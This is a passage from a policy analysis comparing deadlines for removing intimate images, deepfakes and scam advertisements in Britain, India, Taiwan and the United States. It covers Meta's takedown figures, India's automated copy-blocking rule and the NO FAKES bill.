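Britain has passed one measure aimed at the person who has the files, but it is not yet in force. Courts will be able to order an offender, once convicted, to delete an intimate image and any other intimate images of the same victim. An offender who disobeys could face up to five years in prison. The order can't remove copies that other people have saved.

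Sharing intimate images is already a priority offence in the UK, so platforms must try to prevent such content from appearing as well as remove it. Osborne Clarke notes that creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone to create one, will also become a priority offence. For a service like X, this could matter more than the 48-hour limit, because Ofcom could ask why the company's own chatbot had accepted a request for such an image.

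Regulators will need better data to tell whether removed images reappear. X has started sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about hate and terrorist content. A similar report on intimate images could show how many victims had to complain again, and how many of those new complaints concerned copies rather than newly made fakes.

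## India's three-hour rule: speed, automation and political speech

India gives platforms three hours to remove content after a government or court order, while Britain and the United States give them 48 hours after a victim's report. Since February 2026, large platforms in India have also had to use software to find and block identical copies. Meta restricted 5.44 million items on Facebook and Instagram in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier. The duty to block copies probably accounts for far more of this increase than the shorter deadline does. Meta's figures show very little about sexual deepfakes or impersonation.

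### What changed in February 2026

India's IT ministry (MeitY) issued the amendment on 10 February, and it took effect ten days later, according to *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm JSA. The amendment shortened several time limits. MeitY's FAQ, *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), lists the three below, which apply to removing content.

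| What starts the clock | Content | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government or court order | Any unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint | Nudity, sexual content, NCII and "morphed" content | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaints that ask for removal | Other content the rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |

The two-hour limit would help the colleague in the earlier example most, because her own complaint starts it. "Morphed" content may also include fakes without nudity, in which case the economist could complain about the scam video directly instead of waiting for an official to act. *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline* (Aryan, 2026) describes the limit more narrowly, as one for non-consensual intimate imagery.

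The shorter limits apply to all content, "not just AI-generated posts", according to an explainer reposted by LexisNexis as *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). The amendment made clear that the existing rules on unlawful "information" cover synthetic media (Bar and Bench, 2026).

The parts about AI deal mainly with labels and prevention. Companies that offer AI tools must label lawful synthetic media prominently and embed permanent metadata that identifies its origin. The government dropped its proposal that labels cover 10% of an image or of a clip's duration, according to The Annapurna Express' *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule*. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. Hogan Lovells' list of exclusions does not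 mention satire or parody, so a realistic political spoof would need a label too.

The amendment also changed Rule 4(4), which previously required large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools. They must now use such tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to content they have removed after an official notice (Sinha, 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*). The rule also requires "appropriate human oversight" and periodic checks of the tools for accuracy and bias (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*). A platform that fails in any of these duties risks losing its safe harbour.

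### Two legal routes and one portal

Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes the two main ways Indian officials can get a post removed. One is Section 69A of the Information Technology Act of 2000, which allows blocking orders on specified grounds, such as national sovereignty and public order. India's Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). Sinha writes that the court did so because the grounds were narrow, orders had to give written reasons, and the people affected had a chance to be heard.

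Section 79(3)(b) instead works through safe harbour, the legal protection a platform can lose if it leaves content up after an authority notifies it that the content is unlawful. The notice can be based on any Indian law, not just the grounds in Section 69A. In 2023 the government authorised federal and state agencies, including the police, to send these notices. Rule 3(1)(d), which contains the three-hour limit, governs this second route, so the shortest deadline applies to the orders with the fewest safeguards.

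Since 2024, agencies have sent their notices through Sahyog, an online portal that the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set up. Authorised police officers can use it to send takedown orders in bulk, according to The Wire. X calls Sahyog a "censorship portal" and has challenged it in court.

In *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025), MeitY said it had changed the rule to make the process more open, hold officials to account and add safeguards. The journalist Sachin Gupta's experience a year later suggests that oversight of the notices was still weak. X sent Gupta two takedown notices from police in different districts, both signed off by inspectors. Gupta told Singh that senior officers in both districts said they knew nothing about the notices (*‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, 2026).

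Agencies used this route to flag 298,000 web addresses on social media between March and July 2026, and state governments were responsible for over 82% of them, according to government figures in Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). That is about 60,000 a month, compared with about 18 orders a month under the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content, which covers far less.

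For the same five months, Mathrubhumi, citing The Indian Express, reports nearly 195,000 directions to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. It attributes them all to the central government, which is hard to reconcile with official figures that leave only about 54,000 addresses for central agencies. The newspaper's figure may include state orders that passed through the central portal.

### What Meta counted

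Meta has published half-yearly figures for India since 2013. The table combines recent figures from Zahra's *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (2026), Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why*, and Vengattil and Kalra.

| Period | Items restricted in India |
|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | 1,090 |
| January–June 2023 | 9,470 |
| July–December 2023 | 4,460 |
| January–June 2025 | 28,000 |
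| July–December 2025 | 41,357 |
| January–June 2026 | 5,440,000 |

Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* explains that these are items Meta restricted in a country because of local law, although they did not break its own rules. The total covers posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram but excludes another 20,000 items Meta restricted on Threads. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) reports that restricted posts normally remain visible outside India.

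Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to more legal requests. It says automated compliance produced most of the restrictions, but no exact count of automated matches appears to be public. If 10,000 accounts post the same video, an official's order to remove one copy could add 10,000 items to the total.

The 5.44 million local-law restrictions do not include the child exploitation content that Meta acted on under its own rules in the same six months. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) puts that content at 5.3 million pieces, over 98% of which Meta found without anyone reporting them.

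### Did the deadline cause the rise?

The three-hour limit and the duty to block copies took effect on the same day, so comparing the months before and after cannot separate their effects. The number of official notices is more useful for this. Even if all 298,000 flagged addresses had been on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta had restricted every one by the end of June, they would make up only 5.5% of the 5.44 million items.

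The total depends on how many items officials flag and how many Meta restricts for each one. If Meta restricted roughly one item per flagged item in late 2025, the rise from 41,357 to 298,000 flagged items would alone have multiplied the total by about 7. To reach 5.44 million, Meta must also have restricted about 18 items for each one flagged. This estimate is rough because the 298,000 covers every platform and includes July but omits court orders and the first two months of the year. The true ratio for Meta is probably higher than 18, since many of the flagged items were on other platforms.

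More orders are therefore part of the explanation, despite what Meta says. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, reports nearly 200,000 removal orders between March and July 2026, against 2,300 for an earlier period ending in 2025, though the two numbers may not count the same thing. Google also disclosed requests covering more than 65,000 pieces of content in India in the first half of 2026, its highest total yet. Each order also gives Meta's software another item to search for, so more orders and automatic matching multiply each other's effect.

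Sahyog alone can't explain the timing of the jump, because it had already been running for more than a year, but it probably made the later growth in orders easier. Political events may also have added to the demand. Student protests over alleged exam leaks began in Delhi in early June, but too late to account for much of a total that ends on 30 June.

A change in counting is also an unlikely cause. Meta already included automatic restrictions in its report for late 2025, when its worldwide total was 27.8 million, slightly more than the 27.1 million of early 2026. India has since joined the few countries where Meta automatically restricts content on a large scale. Indonesia, another of these countries, had 20.6 million restrictions in early 2026, more than 20 million of them for alleged breaches of gambling laws. Its total has been falling as Meta reduces automated blocking there. The national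 figures therefore depend heavily on how Meta's software operates and are a poor measure of how much governments ask Meta to remove.

Meta's restrictions were already rising before the amendment. If the 48% growth between the two halves of 2025 had continued, Meta would have restricted about 61,000 items in early 2026, but it restricted 89 times that number. Meta would probably have restricted nearly as many items, only later, if the government had added the duty to block copies but kept the 36-hour limit. If it had cut the limit to three hours without adding that duty, the total could hardly have exceeded the number of items that officials flagged.

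The deadline may have indirectly affected which orders Meta accepts. Iyer writes that Meta has reportedly connected its systems directly to Sahyog to meet the deadline, so that they process orders without staff review. If that is right, Meta now carries out some orders that an employee would have questioned, and its software then searches for copies of the removed posts too. But Meta had already complied with many orders under the 36-hour limit, and nobody has published the share it refused before or after the change.

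### No figures on speed or intimate images

Meta's total doesn't show whether harmful content came down faster. There appear to be no public data on how long platforms take to carry out Indian orders or how many people saw the posts before removal. X's website has no recent figures on Indian removal requests, and Google gives no details about its automated tools.

There also appear to be no figures on complaints under the two-hour limit. The count of local-law restrictions does not provide them, because it excludes everything Meta removes under its own rules. Those rules prohibit non-consensual intimate images, so a sexual deepfake that Meta took down in two hours would normally not be among the 5.44 million items. This total could have stayed the same even if fake nudes had become much easier or harder to remove in India.

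In the second half of 2025, before the new deadline, Meta restricted over 22,000 items under court orders about AI-generated content showing local politicians, more than half of its Indian total, according to Meta's *India*. In 2026 it again restricted AI-generated depictions of public figures, along with content related to online gaming, gender-based harassment, threats to India's sovereignty and incitement of hostility between communities. Zahra gives no breakdown by subject, so the share of synthetic media in the 2026 total is unknown.

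Even the 22,000 removed items can't be counted as separate harmful fakes, because the category could include obvious cartoons as well as videos of invented confessions, and many copies of either. To find out how much was impersonation and how much was satire, researchers would need a sample of the items and the orders that led to their removal.

### Satire, journalism and opposition posts

In one documented case, Meta restricted two AI-generated videos from the opposition Congress party that showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani, according to Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India*. Meta said the videos did not break its own rules. It restricted them because Delhi Police had sent takedown notices, and it could have lost its safe harbour by ignoring them.

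Most of the other known cases do not involve synthetic media. In late 2026 the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy posted a satirical comment on X about a regional party's position on a bill. X restricted it within hours at MeitY's request. Instagram restricted the account of Satish Acharya, a prominent political cartoonist, from September to October.

News organisations have lost posts as well. The Wire reported that Meta restricted a report by The Hindu about a woman injured by pellets in Kashmir, and a post by the news site Scroll about other pellet victims awaiting compensation. Instagram also blocked reels by LiveLaw, a legal news site, about Supreme Court proceedings. *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* describes the removal of an investigative video after government orders.

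Several restrictions coincided with protests. The Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement that grew out of a judge's remark about unemployed young people, had its Instagram account temporarily blocked in India after a protest on 20 July. Alt News (2026) reported that two opposition groups, the Aam Aadmi Party and the Indian Youth Congress, complained in August that Meta was repeatedly removing their posts. On 11 October, the day after a large demonstration in Delhi, Instagram restricted a reel of a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her. The reel already had more than 11 million views.

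By mid-October, the digital rights group SFLC.in had documented over 200 restrictions linked to that month's protests. Its *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) includes posts by journalists, opposition politicians, activists and people sharing memes. The group also sent Meta a list of verified cases since 20 July. Some users on the list had received no explanation, and others had learned only that an automated system was responsible (SFLC.in, 2026).

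These cases show that the system restricts political speech, but no one can calculate an error rate from them. SFLC.in learns about posts whose owners complain publicly, which fraudsters are unlikely to do. Most of the cases also date from after June, so they are not among the 5.44 million items. Even if only 1% of those items were lawful, Meta would have wrongly restricted more than 54,000.

Automatic matching is a particular risk for journalism because the same file can be unlawful in one post and lawful in another. One of Gupta's posts showed an activist announcing a provocative ritual at an Islamic seminary. A supporter might share that video to rally a crowd, while a reporter might share it to warn people. Gupta argues that authorities should pursue those who make hate speech instead of those who report it. Even accurate matching software can't make that distinction if it compares only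 the files.

### How identical is "exactly identical"?

On 25 November 2026, Manu Jain, who runs social media for the Indian Youth Congress, the Congress party's youth wing, petitioned the Delhi High Court to strike down the duty to block copies. *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that the petition challenges the constitutionality of Rule 4(4) and names MeitY, the Home Ministry and Meta as respondents.

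Jain's evidence is a set of posts that Meta blocked in India between 29 September and 23 November. They include a birthday greeting between party workers, a wedding invitation handed to the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, and a tribute to Gandhi's father. According to the petition, the posts have only Gandhi's name or photograph in common. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) describes the resulting allegation that Meta used the name and photographs as keywords for blocking.

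If the posts are as different as the petition claims, exact matching of whole posts cannot explain the restrictions. Meta might have set its software to accept looser matches, or the software might compare single pictures instead of whole posts. In that case, if an official had ordered the removal of one post with a portrait of Gandhi, every greeting or invitation that reused the portrait would count as a match, and Meta could still call the portrait an identical copy. Officials could also have ordered some of the removals directly, although none of the notices mentioned a government or court order.

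The court could settle this by asking Meta for the original item that each restricted post matched. Meta opposed the petition at a hearing on 3 December, but its reported arguments didn't address the matches. Its lawyer said the dispute over the law was between the petitioner and the central government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). Meta also argued that the Youth Congress had not followed the grievance procedure (Tiwari, 2026, in the newspaper Jagran, in Hindi). The court adjourned the case until 18 January.

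Meta has called its system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining, and has restored some of the blocked posts. It told the Congress party that it is neutral between parties and only follows Indian law. LiveLaw has separately challenged Rule 4(4), and the Delhi High Court issued notice in that case on 19 November.

### Telling users who asked

India's rules don't require anyone to tell users who ordered a removal, which makes it hard for them to challenge it. But in October 2026 a High Court held that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice, the principle that people should be able to answer a case against them (Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026)).

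In most countries, Meta tells users which authority requested a restriction. Its report for late 2025 listed India among seven exceptions, mainly because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations. X told Rangaswamy that the request came from MeitY, so a platform can evidently notify users in at least some Indian cases. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi whose video about a women's reservation bill disappeared, did not learn why or who had requested it, and had no way to appeal.

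Notice is harder to give for automatic matches, because nobody has issued an order about the copy itself. Telling a user that their post matched another would be of little use without showing them the original post and the order against it. A successful appeal against that order should also restore all the copies, so that the people who posted them do not each have to appeal against the same mistake.

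### The case for speed

The government defends its orders mainly by pointing to the content they target. Its press office says most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the content taken down after the youth protests was political, but it examined a much smaller set of removals, so its finding does not contradict the government's claim. The government has not released the orders that would let outsiders check that claim. Surya and Usmani's publication filed a freedom-of-information request about notices sent through Sahyog and received no answer.

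Faster removal can help a lot against fraud and sexual images. If an image's views halve every 24 hours and an official orders its removal as soon as it appears, taking it down after three hours prevents about 92% of the views, compared with 35% after 36 hours. If the official takes two days to issue the order, the figures fall to 23% and 9%. Meta restricted some of the Youth Congress posts months after publication, when acting a day and a half sooner would have made little difference to how many people saw them.

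Speed also matters when a fake appears on the eve of an election. Under the old limit, a platform could leave a fake confession up until voting had ended and still comply. But an official can use the same three-hour deadline to get a genuine recording taken down, and a court is unlikely to restore it before people vote. The main protection against this is the official's own judgment.

### What a platform can review in three hours

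When the government announced the limit, Reuters reported that Meta, YouTube and X could find it hard to comply. The companies have published little detail about what their staff can check in that time. The reported 195,000 directions to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube average 1,275 a day, or 53 an hour. If each direction took one reviewer an hour, the platforms would together need roughly 53 reviewers on duty around the clock. At $20 an hour, their pay would total about $9.3 million a year.

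Meta and Google can afford that, so volume alone does not explain why Meta would let software carry out the orders. Sudden bursts of orders would be harder to handle, especially if hundreds arrived in several languages during a protest. An hour is too short to establish whether a politician really said something, and three hours is rarely enough to get a court to suspend an order.

Companies have little incentive to review removal orders. If a reviewer decides that an order is wrong, the company must still comply or risk losing its safe harbour. Executives can face legal risk too. Police in Hyderabad opened a case against Meta's head in India, Arun Srinivas, over AI-generated videos that allegedly targeted Modi, according to Manifest Media's *Meta apologises over temporary restriction on PM Modi's post*. Restoring Meta's 36-hour deadline would not change these risks, and Meta would have no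 reason to delay software that already acts on orders automatically.

A human check would help most before the software starts looking for copies. By the earlier estimate, one wrong order leads to about 18 restrictions, so a reviewer who catches it prevents the other 17 as well. If the law allowed it, the platform could remove the reported post within three hours and take longer to act on the copies. Copies of a real intimate image would then stay up longer, so NCII would need an exception.

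The government itself has complained about errors. In August 2026 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised to the IT minister after Meta mistakenly restricted a post by Modi. Outlook Business reports that MeitY officials have also told the company not to mistake authentic posts from verified accounts for synthetic media, and that sensitive cases need a "human-in-the-loop". A rule for verified accounts would protect ministers and well-known politicians, but not a user like Kumar with no such status.

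## Impersonation in scam advertisements: Taiwan's 24-hour rule and the US NO FAKES bill

An intimate image can hurt its subject again each time someone new sees it, so even a late removal may prevent further harm. Fraudulent impersonation mostly hurts viewers, and it can do so within minutes. Once a retired saver has sent money to a trading scheme recommended by a fake economist, removing the video protects later viewers but doesn't bring the money back. The damage is just as hard to reverse when a fake confession changes someone's vote.

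Reports also tend to come late, because the economist may never see the advertisement and viewers who believe it have no reason to report it until they have lost money. Some uses of the economist's face are lawful, including news, parody and licensed endorsements.

Taiwan's anti-fraud law avoids part of this difficulty because it targets fraud rather than the use of someone's likeness. An official who reports the video has to establish that the trading scheme is a scam, but not what the economist said or approved.

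### What Taiwan requires of platforms

Taiwan's president promulgated the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 31 July 2024. The full text is in the official gazette, 總統府公報. The Act's advertising rules apply only to platforms above a certain size. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, lists Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok as covered platforms.

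Article 32 of the Act requires a platform to remove or restrict an advertisement that it knows to be fraudulent, either on its own initiative or within the period that applies to official notices. The digital ministry, rather than the Act, set that period at 24 hours. The police, the ministry and other authorities can send notices. Members of the public can report advertisements through a government portal, but the 24 hours normally begin only when an authority sends a notice.

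The platform must also suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period and give the police the advertiser's details, along with any messaging accounts and phone numbers in the advertisement. If it fails to do any of this, it becomes jointly liable with the advertiser for the losses of people who believed the advertisement. A victim could then claim the whole loss from Meta after the fraudster has disappeared. But a platform that acts 23 hours after a notice has met the deadline, even if viewers lost money before then.

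Other duties apply before publication. Since 1 January 2025, platforms have had to verify who places and who pays for each advertisement, and show viewers that information. Advertisements must also disclose any deepfake or AI-generated image of a person. Under the ministry's rules, platforms can verify identity by combining an identity document with a further check, such as a one-time password, a matching bank account or a live video of the person holding the document.

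A platform that fails to remove an advertisement in time is normally fined NT$500,000 to NT$10 million (about $17,000 to $345,000). In serious cases the fine can reach NT$100 million, and the ministry can have internet providers slow or block the platform. The Act protects platforms from claims over harm they cause by complying, and its platform rules give advertisers no right of appeal. As under the American law on intimate images, a platform therefore risks much more by leaving something up than by removing it wrongly.

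There appears to be no public count of wrongly removed advertisements, but software can mistake a warning for a scam. In July 2025 Meta's software removed a Taiwanese police post that listed the signs of fraudulent job offers, and human reviewers upheld the removal. Meta restored the post only after the police appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. The removal has no known connection to the 24-hour rule.

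### Fines for disclosure and for delay

Taiwan first fined Meta in May 2025, charging NT$500,000 for each of two advertisements that did not properly identify who was behind them (Taipei Times, 2025). A second fine, of NT$15 million, was also for failing to disclose advertisers, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*.

The first known fine for missing the deadline came that August and was much smaller, at NT$2.5 million (TVBS News, *Meta fined NT$2.5 million for ad removal delay*, 2025). Taipei's city government had been sending Meta paper notices every one or two days since May, and it reported missed deadlines to the Ministry of Digital Affairs on 18 June and 14 July. Late removal accounted for about 14% of the NT$18.5 million fined in these three decisions.

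In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta another NT$5 million for failing to disclose AI-generated likenesses and NT$5 million for failing to deal properly with scam advertisements. Meta responded that it had handled more than 99% of reported web addresses within 24 hours, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. That figure measures only how quickly Meta acted after being notified.

Reports without official backing seem far less likely to lead to removal. Between December 2025 and March 2026, consumer groups from 13 countries reported nearly 900 suspected illegal advertisements to Meta, TikTok and Google. The companies removed 27% and rejected or ignored 52%, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟初步认定Meta诈骗广告防控违规* (2026). The comparison with Taiwan is loose, because officials may report clearer cases and the European test covered three companies, but the finding is consistent with the reporting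 experiment on X.

三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」* reports that opposition legislators in Taiwan consider the fines too low, at an average of NT$31,000 per case. The lowest fine in the Act's platform rules is NT$100,000, so their average must include many cases that brought no separate fine. They also cited official figures showing fraud losses of NT$164.3 billion (more than US$5 billion) over two years, with 90% of scam advertisements appearing on Meta's platforms.

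### Did scam advertisements decline?

Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to figures that the Ministry of Digital Affairs published in September. Meta found these itself, so the total is little help in judging the deadline for official notices. TikTok's figure is more relevant because it covers advertisements that the authorities reported. TikTok removed 45,063 of these between October 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 250 a day.

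King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) puts Meta's removals at more than 3.1 million in the first half of 2026, or over 500,000 a month, up from about 350,000 in the earlier part of the period. These figures don't show whether people saw fewer scams, because Meta may have become better at finding them or fraudsters may have submitted more.

The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had reduced the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96% and of identity impersonation by 94%. mashdigi's *Meta removed 7.8 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* also reports a 70% fall in losses from fake investments. But some fraudsters may have changed their methods, as Meta reported a 733% increase in one-page shopping scams, which sell goods through a single throwaway web page and don't depend on impersonating a celebrity.

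Carrier Management (2025) republished a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents. The documents show that before Taiwan required every advertiser to verify its identity, about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of the company's rules against false advertising or banned products. In Meta's tests in markets that required verification, including Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%.

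Some of that reduction occurred because advertisements moved to other countries. When Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's software showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries where the advertiser had bought space. The company recovered much of the lost revenue this way. According to one document, the harm would move too. The decline in Taiwan therefore overstates the benefit worldwide.

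Official counts can also mislead if they depend on what a platform lets regulators see. In Japan, Meta identified the keywords and celebrity names people used to search its public Ad Library for scams, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found. This removed real scams but made the library look cleaner than the platform as a whole. Meta denies that the practice was misleading. Reuters does not report that Meta did this in Taiwan, so the Japanese case is a reason to check the ministry's method but not to reject its figures.

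### Separating the deadline from verification

Taipei Times (2023) reported in October that platforms in Taiwan had to remove suspected investment scam advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 per violation. Fraudsters were then using the names of well-known people, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Regulators remained dissatisfied with Meta's response and later extended identity verification to all advertisers.

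That sequence suggests that a deadline with modest fines was not enough. But it does not show how much verification contributed, because Taiwan also raised the penalties, began scanning Meta's advertisements with its own AI system, opened the reporting portal and set up partnerships to detect scams.

Meta's 29% reduction comes closest to a separate estimate of verification's effect. If verification cut 100 scam advertisements to 71, and all the measures together cut them to 4, the other measures would have removed 94% of the remainder. But this calculation mixes different counts, because the ministry's 96% reduction covers only investment scams and Meta's figure covers scams in general. The evidence cannot show how much of the decline came from the 24-hour limit.

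The threat of large fines evidently mattered for verification. Taiwanese regulators warned Meta of a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the total would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and the company hurried to comply. But Taiwan imposed only about $590,000 in fines in 2025, less than 0.2% of the $342 million a year that Meta had earned there from advertising that broke its rules.

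Meta estimated that worldwide verification would be much more expensive, costing about $2 billion plus a possible loss of up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Its spokesperson told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. Verification can miss fraudsters who use stolen or rented identities. One internal analysis found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares total amounts, verified advertisers still produced a third of the problematic advertising.

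Meta can also choose how certain it must be of fraud before it bans an advertiser. Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham found that it banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. It charged other likely scammers higher rates to discourage them. If the software's estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a 90% score would be fraudsters, and Meta would still sell them ad space.

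European regulators are pressing Meta on prevention. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam advertisements breached the DSA (AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026)). The Commission's examples included AI-made endorsements by public figures, and it suggested that Meta verify advertisers and make reporting easier. The maximum fine is 6% of global revenue, which would have been about $9.9 billion in 2024, roughly the same as Meta's two cost estimates combined.

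### The NO FAKES bill

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover the economist's video, but the NO FAKES bill would give the economist a federal right to object to it. According to Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, the bill would give everyone, famous or not, an intellectual property right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People and companies that make or distribute an unauthorised replica could be liable.

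According to Particle News' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act*, the bill would require platforms to remove an unauthorised replica after a valid notice, and the uploader could respond with a counter-notice. The bill has exceptions for uses such as news and parody. Heirs could control the right to a person's replicas for up to 70 years after the person's death.

The version of the NO FAKES bill introduced in 2025 required removal as soon as technically and practically feasible, with no limit in hours, followed by the use of digital fingerprints to keep matching copies offline. It also made people liable for knowingly false notices. Senators have since revised the bill, so the details may have changed.

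As with intimate images, a duty to block re-uploads would work against the same video posted from a new account, but not against a new script read in the same cloned voice. It could also block news reports that show the clip, a risk that India's automatic matching also creates for journalists.

Performers have campaigned hardest for the bill. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* says its members spent two years advocating for it. A convincing imitation can compete with a singer's own work, as when someone released a fake song by Drake and The Weeknd. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) quotes the head of the record industry's trade body as saying that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes. That figure shows public concern, but it isn't evidence that the bill would work.

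The sponsors also present the bill as a measure against fraud. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), Blackburn says AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass". But the bill protects the person whose likeness is used, so the economist could demand removal and sue, while the saver who lost money would gain no claim. Taiwan's joint liability rule gives the saver a claim if the platform failed to act.

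Technology companies are divided over the NO FAKES bill. OpenAI supports it, according to *NO FAKES Act clears US Senate Judiciary Committee on voice vote* (Scherer, 2026). NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, argues that the bill would give platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (Ground News) reports this objection, the American Civil Liberties Union's opposition, and a maximum penalty of $750,000. That maximum is about 14 times the TAKE IT DOWN Act's penalty per violation, and parody and news are much more common in the content NO FAKES covers than in the content TAKE IT DOWN covers. NetChoice's concern is therefore plausible, even with a counter-notice procedure.

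Tech Jack Solutions reports that EFF and the advocacy group Public Knowledge question whether the bill's speech exceptions are adequate. They also worry that people could sign away their likeness by clicking through a contract. The bill would limit licences to ten years, but a licence buried in an app's terms could cause a lot of harm in that time.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES bill on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. No House committee had considered the companion bill by then, and neither chamber is known to have passed its version since. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, three Republicans raised concerns about free speech despite the unanimous vote, and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, raised concerns about the obligations on platforms. One of the three Republicans, Ted Cruz, had co-sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

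The FTC has begun to examine the same problem as a consumer protection issue, and in September 2026 it requested public comment on platforms' role in impersonation scams. The request does not require platforms to remove anything, but a fraud inquiry can cover how platforms accept advertisers and profit from them, which a right over one's own likeness does not address.

### An advertisement that ends before anyone reports it

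Suppose the economist's video starts running at midnight and stops at 6:00, and a viewer reports it at 8:00. Even immediate removal would come two hours after the last view. A three-hour limit would expire at 11:00 and a 24-hour limit at 8:00 the next day, or later if the clock starts after the report.

ETtoday's *Meta廣告審核又出包！AI色情工具竟拿女性政治人物製作深偽影片* (2026) describes 32 advertisements for an AI pornography tool that ran on Meta's platforms for about 5 to 46 hours each. Most had fewer than ten views, and none were investment scams, but a fraudster can buy equally short campaigns.

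Because the advertisements are paid, the table assumes a steady rate of views instead of a half-life. It shows the share of views that removal prevents if someone reports the advertisement after eight hours and the platform takes all the time allowed.

| Planned length of advertisement | 3-hour limit | 24-hour limit | 48-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 46 hours | 76% | 30% | 0% |
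| 7 days | 93% | 81% | 67% |

A deadline can therefore greatly limit long campaigns, but fraudsters can avoid it by running campaigns that end before the deadline. In Taiwan, an official must also send a notice, so a city that writes to Meta only every other day may delay removal by up to two more days.

Advertiser verification happens before an ad runs, so if the fraudster can't pass the identity check, the video never appears and nobody has to report it. If Meta's highest estimate held for these campaigns, verification would stop 29 out of 100. It would also give the police a name to investigate, though the name might be stolen. Singapore plans to broaden its rules on using facial recognition to prevent impersonation of public figures. Such a check could flag the economist's face even when the advertiser has valid identity documents, but a genuine endorsement would then need proof of consent.

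A payment delay takes effect after the viewer decides to pay and before the fraudster can withdraw the money. Suppose a saver sees the advertisement at 2:00 and transfers money at 3:00, and the bank holds first payments to a new recipient for 24 hours. The report at 8:00 is too late to prevent any views, but the police and the bank still have 19 hours to identify the recipient's account and stop the transfer. The messaging accounts and phone numbers that Taiwanese platforms must hand over could help them identify it.

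Taiwan's January 2026 amendments allow banks and cryptocurrency businesses to pause transactions on suspicious accounts, a narrower measure than an automatic hold on payments to every new recipient. A general hold would also delay legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a flat, so a bank might limit it to large sums. The hold also fails if nobody connects the account to the scam in time. This is a serious weakness against investment fraud, because a victim may believe in the profits for weeks.
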